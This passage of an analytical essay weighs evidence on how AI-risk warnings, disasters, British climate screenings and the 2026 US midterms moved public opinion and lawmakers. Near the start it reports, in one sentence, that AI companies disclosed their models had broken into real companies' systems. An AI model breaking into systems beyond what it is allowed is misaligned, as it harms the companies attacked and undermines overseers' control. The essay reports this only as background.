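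The warnings were not the only possible cause of the poll results and the new members. From July into September, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems. On 12 September, the day before the poll began, Anthropic's chief executive published his essay in favour of slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The poll therefore measured the combined effect of the break-ins, the resignation and the essay. Nobody appears to have published search figures for those weeks, or a poll that asked Americans the same question about extinction just before and just after Coxon's post.

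Dates can rule out some explanations of why politicians propose a bill. According to SmarterArticles, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to pause AI development on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Publicity from the resignation therefore can't have been their reason for proposing it, although Sanders also promised the bill in the days afterward. The publicity may have won the bill more attention.

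The same problem affects near-term harms. Advocates of starting with harms to children cite the jump in searches after Adam Raine's death as support for their message, but people were reacting to an event outside any campaign's control.

Wiblin expects further incidents to suddenly increase public worry. He also argues that politicians especially fear being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. If he is right, a campaign that seems to achieve nothing in a quiet year may still make inaction riskier for politicians later, because the warnings will be on record when something goes wrong.

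American law on oil spills offers some support. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills without passing a comprehensive law. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and by August 1990 the Oil Pollution Act was in force. The spill made legislation urgent, but much of the Act's text came out of the earlier debate. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied such disasters in the 1990s, called them focusing events and found that they change policy more readily when organised groups are ready to use them. To help AI campaigners, an accident would have to be serious enough to alarm people and mild enough for them to survive, and nobody can count on such an accident happening.

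### Screenings and signatures in Britain

Even a worried and active public achieves little unless lawmakers respond. The most detailed recent evidence comes from a British campaign for the government to hold a televised emergency briefing on climate change and nature loss. Since the spring of 2026, local groups have shown the campaign's 50-minute film, usually followed by a discussion. They encourage audience members to ask their MPs to sign a statement supporting the briefing.

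CAST, a research centre that studies how societies respond to climate change, evaluated the screenings jointly with the campaign's own team. CAST's *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) reports that each earlier screening in a constituency was associated with 17% higher odds that the local MP would sign in any given week. For an MP with a 2% chance of signing in a given week, that association corresponds to a chance of about 2.3% with one extra screening and about 4.3% with five.

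The screenings may have caused only part of this correlation, or none of it. A constituency with many keen environmentalists will hold more screenings, and its residents would probably have written to their MP anyway. National publicity for the campaign may also have encouraged both screenings and signatures as the year went on. Some MPs were sympathetic from the start. Scott Arthur, MP for Edinburgh South West, hosted a screening himself and then signed the call (Arthur 2026, *From Screening to Action*). His constituency counts as one where a signature followed a screening, though his own views could account for both.

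CAST collected figures on residents' age, education and attitudes to the climate, which can help account for differences between places but can't measure an MP's private sympathies or a local organiser's energy. To measure the effect of screenings properly, the campaign could offer help with holding one to a random half of the constituencies that had held none, and compare how many MPs signed in each half.

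The audience surveys have the same weakness. The share of people extremely worried about climate change rose from 68% before the film to 83% after it, but the second survey had fewer than half as many respondents. Of those who answered within 80 minutes of the start, 59% intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those who answered after more than two hours. CAST recommends making time for discussion partly because of this difference. Discussion may well help, but people who stay for two hours on a weekday evening are also likely to be keener than those who leave after the film.

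A related petition, started by the naturalist Chris Packham, had a more certain effect. The UK Parliament considers any petition on its website for debate once it has 100,000 signatures, and this one gained more than 138,000. It was debated in November, when MPs from several parties backed a televised briefing, as Self (2026) reports in *Cross-party MPs call for televised climate briefing in packed debate*. Campaigners on AI can use the same rule to seek a debate, though a debate doesn't oblige the government to do anything.

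### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Voters have more power over lawmakers in an election than through a petition, and the American midterms were the first in which AI was a prominent subject. Surveys of those who voted seem to contradict each other. In *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

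Both can be right, because a voter can call AI a major factor, along with corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, and still have based their vote on the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks say that AI's influence on the races for Congress is unclear, even though their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety and so has a reason to find a large effect.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* better shows how far opinion moved votes. In its exit polls, most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For these voters, a clear opinion about a building near their home did not outweigh party loyalty. A more remote fear of extinction would probably affect their votes even less.

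Losses by the industry's supporters don't by themselves show that voters rejected the industry, though some journalists have read the results that way. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had favoured the industry. Interpreting that figure requires the equivalent for Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of them had also favoured the industry, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to have done so even if their position had no effect on the result. Republicans in Congress support data centres far more than Democrats do, so a swing against the party for any reason would also remove supporters of data centres.

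Political funds from the AI and cryptocurrency industries backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The totals combine two industries, and the losers may have been unpopular for other reasons. Still, a lawmaker who has been avoiding AI regulation for fear of that money now has examples of candidates who won against it.

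Extinction played little visible part in any of this. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, and the examples Newsweek describes are about living costs, tax breaks and favours to donors. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told the magazine that the election "was about costs and corruption". Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills covered that voters felt the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one particular thing AI was doing. An advocate could connect that feeling to superintelligence, but few candidates appear to have tried.

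The pressure reached Congress before the vote. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, a Republican who had supported the industry, responded to his voters' complaint about their electricity bills by sponsoring legislation to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, was running advertisements that accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies and billionaires. The legislation failed, and Husted lost his seat.
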